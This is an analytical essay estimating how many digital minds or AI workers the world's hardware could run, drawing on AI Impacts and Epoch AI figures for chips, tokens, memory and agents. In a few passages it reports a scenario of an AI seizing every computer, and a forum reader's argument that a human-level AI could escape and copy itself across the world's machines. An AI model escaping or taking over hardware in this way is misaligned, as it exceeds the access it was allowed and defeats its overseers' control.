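Communication delay is a serious problem for Grace's scenario at 10^18 FLOPS. A single mind would have needed about 30 machines as fast as Tianhe-2, so most minds would have been spread across many smaller computers. Simulations typically update all neurons and synapses every 0.1 milliseconds, and light travels only 30 kilometres in that time, so a brain simulated on laptops across several continents would run far slower than a real one. Simulating only the moments when neurons fire can cut the computation by a few orders of magnitude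 and reduce the traffic between chips, but it works less well for densely connected, very active networks.

If a mind needs 10^15 FLOPS, the problem is much smaller, because Tianhe-2 alone was fast enough for more than 30 minds. The phones and games consoles counted in the total would still have been awkward to use.

A reader of Grace's post raised a different worry, that the payroll comparison understates what the minds could do. Coordination may be the main limit on how fast a group gains power, and digital minds could copy good working practices, test new ones against each other and spread the best ones at once. This weakens the step from "as many minds as Facebook's staff" to "as powerful as Facebook", though it doesn't change the number of minds. It is hard to say by how much, since nobody had seen such an organization in 2016.

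It is also unclear what counts as one mind. Hardware that could run 1,500 minds at human speed could instead run 150 at ten times that speed, or 15,000 at a tenth of it. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, notes that counting operations avoids having to decide which systems are separate individuals, but requires some idea of what the totals mean and how much of the hardware is in use. Shiller instead mainly counts the roles that AI systems fill, such as virtual friends. One model on one cluster might be a virtual friend to a hundred users, and would then count as a hundred minds.

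### An argument about sentience

One writer in the effective altruism movement, which looks for ways to do the most good, used AI Impacts' figures to estimate that the world's hardware would overtake the combined computing power of all human brains some time before the end of the 22nd century. The writer argued that artificial sentience could be extremely important if computing capacity is a decent proxy for utility, which is roughly the amount of well-being.

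The dates roughly match the 2016 projection, whose extremes run from 8 years to about 150. The proxy is much harder to defend. Carlsmith excludes consciousness and moral status from task performance, so a machine could perform every task a brain can on 10^15 FLOPS without anyone knowing whether it feels anything. Shiller likewise warns that the welfare of digital minds may not track the amount of work they do.

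## How much hardware is there now, and how many AI workers could it run?

The estimate to which AI Impacts now refers its readers, from April 2023, covers only GPUs and TPUs. AI Impacts put their combined capacity at 3.98 × 10^21 FLOPS, with a range of 1.41 × 10^21 to 7.77 × 10^21. The method still multiplies spending by what a dollar buys, but it goes year by year and removes chips that have since failed:

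capacity = sum over all years of (dollars spent on GPUs × FLOPS per dollar × share still working)

The low, middle and high results come from different assumptions about each factor.

| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU market | exponential growth before 2017, none from 2022 to 2023 | slow linear growth before 2017, fast linear growth after | flat from 2010 to 2017, exponential growth into 2023 |
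| FLOPS per dollar | trend for machine-learning GPUs | trend for all GPUs | trend for the best-value GPUs |
| Lifetime | 3 years on average | 6 years on average | every GPU since 2010 still works |
| All GPUs (FLOPS) | 1.40 × 10^21 | 3.95 × 10^21 | 7.71 × 10^21 |
| All TPUs (FLOPS) | 9 × 10^18 | 2.93 × 10^19 | 6.3 × 10^19 |

The market figures for 2017 to 2022 come from consulting firms that keep their methods behind a paywall. A sample of one report suggests that the figures include GPUs built into other products, such as Apple's devices. If they don't, the total could be much too low. AI Impacts called its estimates of hardware lifetimes "highly speculative", since the six-year estimate is based on anecdotes and the three-year estimate on a study of GPUs in data centers. The TPU figure is also mostly guesswork, but this hardly matters because TPUs make up less than 1% of the total. Google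 had disclosed the capacity of only one site, in Oklahoma, and AI Impacts assumed that all seven data centers with TPUs had equal numbers of chips.

As a check, AI Impacts considered PaLM, a Google language model whose training took 2.56 × 10^24 operations over 64 days. Training it would have used about 0.01% of the world's GPU and TPU capacity, which AI Impacts found plausible. The check is loose, because a share of 0.1% might have seemed plausible too.

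In December 2024, AI Impacts added a note that it had not distinguished typical from maximum performance and that its figures were probably based on the maximum. The estimate therefore describes installed capacity, probably at theoretical speeds that real programs rarely reach.

Capacity would have grown by 14% to 51% a year over the seven and a quarter years between the 2016 range and the 2023 best guess. Using the low and high ends of the 2023 estimate widens this to between a slight fall and 66% growth a year. The comparison is only indicative, because it contains errors in opposite directions and nobody has worked out which is larger. The 2023 figure leaves out ordinary processors, which makes growth look slower. It also uses peak speeds for 32-bit arithmetic, while the $3 price behind the 2016 figure came mainly from benchmark speeds for 64-bit arithmetic, which makes growth look faster.

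### Epoch AI's count of AI chips

More recent totals come from sales records. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database covers the dedicated AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or deployed since 2022. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI estimates sales from the company's AI revenue and chip prices. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper-generation chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025.

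Epoch AI then converts every chip into H100-equivalents, dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an Nvidia H100. An A100, the H100's predecessor, counts as about 0.32, and Google's TPU v7 as 2.3. The newest published total is more than 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, from January 2026. Most of the individual estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. They include delivered chips that aren't switched on yet and chips that have been retired, but sales are growing so fast that old chips are a small part of the stock.

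An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so 15 million of them can perform 3 × 10^22. That is 20 to 150 times the 2016 estimate, even though Epoch AI leaves out phones, PCs, games consoles and gaming GPUs. The size of the increase depends heavily on the precision of the operations. The next table uses Nvidia's specifications for the H100 and treats the whole stock as H100s.

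| Precision | One H100 | 15 million H100s | Multiple of the 2016 range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 2 × 10^15 | 3 × 10^22 | 20 to 150 |
| 16-bit | 10^15 | 1.5 × 10^22 | 10 to 75 |
| 32-bit, ordinary arithmetic | 6.7 × 10^13 | 10^21 | 0.7 to 5 |

At 32-bit precision, the total capacity of the AI chips of early 2026 is within the range that AI Impacts gave for all computers in 2015. It is also below AI Impacts' 2023 estimate, presumably because that estimate includes gaming GPUs. Engineers design AI chips for low-precision arithmetic, which is good enough for running language models, so the 8-bit figure is more relevant for counting AI workers. However, the 8-bit figure can't be read as a continuation of the 2016 series.

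The January total is already out of date. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total stock had been growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but its *AI chips* records more recent growth of 2.6-fold in a year. It also records that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. If 2.6-fold growth continued through 2026, the stock would rise from 15 million H100-equivalents to about 39 million by the end of the year, or 8 × 10^22 8-bit operations per second. That growth is faster than the 86% a year of the boom in application-specific chips before 2007.

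### Dividing by the cost of running a model

In 2016 Grace could only divide the world's computing capacity by an estimate of the human brain's. Now that language models exist, it is possible to estimate how much hardware a model needs to do an hour of human work. In October 2025 Epoch AI made this calculation for OpenAI, whose newest model was then GPT-5. It measured work in tokens, the pieces of text that language models read and write, each about three-quarters of a word long.

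1. OpenAI had an estimated 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or 480,000, to run models for users. Chips doing this work reach only about 5% to 30% of their peak speed, which leaves around 10^25 operations a day.
2. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, about two for each parameter that it uses. The hardware could therefore produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
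3. Usage figures give a similar answer. Four billion ChatGPT messages a day, at 4,000 tokens each, plus an allowance for businesses that use the model through their own software, come to about 20 trillion. Combining both approaches gives a median of 19 trillion.
4. Dividing by the number of tokens that match a human working day gives the number of digital workers.

Converting tokens into workers is the hard step, and Epoch AI tried it in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. If an AI worker needed the same number, OpenAI could run 80 million of them. But a token from GPT-5 may not be worth as much as a token of human thought, so the second method used software tasks that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what took a person an hour. At that rate, an eight-hour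 day of work takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI could run 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined median estimate is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI noted that dividing the same hardware by Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOPS per brain gives only about 100,000 brains. (The post calls this gap 500-fold, but its numbers give 70.) A factor of three comes from working hours, since a simulated brain would run day and night and a worker works eight hours. Most of the rest comes from how little compute each token takes. People think at about 8 tokens a second, and GPT-5 needs only 10^12 to 5 × 10^12 FLOPS to match that, several hundred times less than Carlsmith's figure. At the token rates of the METR tasks, it needs about 3 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^14 FLOPS.

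These 7 million digital workers are limited to tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees with them. When GPT-5 succeeded at a debugging job, it cost $1 to $10, compared with $50 to $100 for an engineer's time. Seven million is about 0.2% of the world's workforce, but it is far more than the staff of the leading AI companies, which Epoch AI put at around 10,000. The number therefore matters most if companies use their digital workers for AI research.

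### Why memory sets the limit

The calculation for OpenAI accounts for memory only indirectly, through the low share of peak speed that chips reach. For agents, models that work through long tasks on their own, memory matters more than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows why, using the example of the open model Kimi K2.6 running on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips.

A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read its parameters out of memory. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion of them, which take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack needs almost a millisecond to read them all. Many users can share that reading. What they can't share is the stored context, the intermediate results for all the text in a user's session so far, which the chips also have to read for every new token. For a session of 8,000 tokens this is about 280 megabytes. Reading it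 takes about 0.5 microseconds per token, while the arithmetic takes 0.3, so the processors spend part of their time waiting. (When the model reads a user's prompt it handles many tokens at once, and there the arithmetic is the slower part.)

Agents have long sessions because they accumulate files, instructions and results as they work. At 128,000 tokens, a session's stored context takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, so about 2,900 such sessions would fill the rack's memory. Epoch AI estimated that all the GB200 chips and their GB300 successors sold by the end of 2025, which make up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce 20 billion tokens a second for short sessions but only 500 million for sessions of this length. Epoch AI assumed a minimum of 35 tokens a second per user, so 500 million tokens a second would be enough for at most 14 million agents at once.

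AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, a fast type that manufacturers cannot produce quickly enough, so memory also limits how many chips exist. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses projected shipments of this memory from 2025 through 2027 to estimate how many agents could run. It calculates how many GB300-equivalent chips the memory could supply and multiplies by the number of agents one chip can run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents at once for frontier models, the most capable ones.

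A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so Li and Bye equate these agents with 140 to 700 million full-time workers by hours alone. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, enough to match the hours of 8 billion workers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes this figure as the upper bound.

Both counts measure what the hardware could run, and the number of agents in practice will probably be lower. Delays in building data centers could keep chips idle, and companies will use many of the chips for training and research. To estimate revenue, Li and Bye assumed that only 20% of the computing power would serve paying users, which reduces the 33 to 171 million frontier agents to 7 to 34 million. These agents would still bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current prices, compared with about $1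 trillion for the leading developers at the end of 2027 if their revenue keeps growing fivefold a year. Li and Bye leave open whether there will be enough demand. Current prices are also an unreliable basis for the comparison, because Epoch AI finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls by about 47% a quarter.

Memory also makes FLOPS a poor measure of growth in the capacity to run AI workers. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. A count of workers based on FLOPS alone, like the 2016 one, would have missed almost half of that growth.

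### One developer's chips or the whole planet's

Epoch AI counted OpenAI's hardware in 2025 and a large part of the world's in 2026, while Grace had imagined an AI that seizes every computer there is. In 2024, people already disagreed about which hardware to count. A forum essay that year estimated how many copies of the first human-level AI would exist, counting only the hardware that the developer had used to train it. A training run in 2027, for example, might take 3.9 × 10^27 operations over 100 days. The developer would then have to own or rent about 4.5 × 10^20 FLOPS, enough to run 450,000 copies at 10^15 FLOPS each. The essay argued that rivals would be competing for all other chips and that a government project would not trust its system to outside machines.

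One reader objected that the AI would soon be running on most of the world's computers. Someone could leak or steal the software, the AI could escape and copy itself, or other developers could build their own. Even if none of this happened, a company whose AI can do any remote job could outbid every other customer for cloud computing and use its profits to rent more. If two companies had such an AI, the chips would run AI whichever won the bidding. The reader preferred to divide all the computing power in the world, including home PCs, by 10^14 FLOPS.

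The reply defending the essay was that the first stage might last a long time, because an AI that only just reaches human level is less likely to escape, only two or three developers would be near the frontier, and long-term contracts would tie up much of the world's hardware. The essay had also suggested that progress might stall at around human level, for example because of a government pause or a war that cuts off the supply of chips. The reader answered that a stall wouldn't change how many existing servers run an existing model, which seems right. The point about contracts is stronger, but contracts would only affect how fast the AI spreads.

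Later data shows that AI developers can expand onto hardware they don't own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies. There is also room to expand, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. OpenAI's 1.1 million H100-equivalents were about 7% of the world's 15 million, so counting all AI chips instead of only OpenAI's would multiply the number of workers by about 14. That is much smaller than the 750-fold interval around Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million, so the amount of work done per token is a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of whose chips to count.

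### Is an agent a worker?

Agents already do some work that people used to do, though this is still far from doing a whole job. In a survey of 1,106 employed adults that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos published in August 2026, one in five US workers said AI now does work they had once given to a coworker or contractor.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a direct test of the difference, from 17 November 2026. Kelly Hong gave real tasks from Epoch AI's own work to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. The test covers only one research organization, and a model that falls short of an employee can still do much of an employee's work. But these models are more capable than GPT-5, which the 2025 calculation used, and an hour of their running time was still not equivalent to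 an hour of an employee's work.

Adding up the hours also leaves out how well AI workers could work together. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that even millions of automated researchers might be limited by their ability to divide a problem, coordinate and combine the results. A reader of Grace's 2016 post had instead expected digital minds to be unusually good at coordinating.
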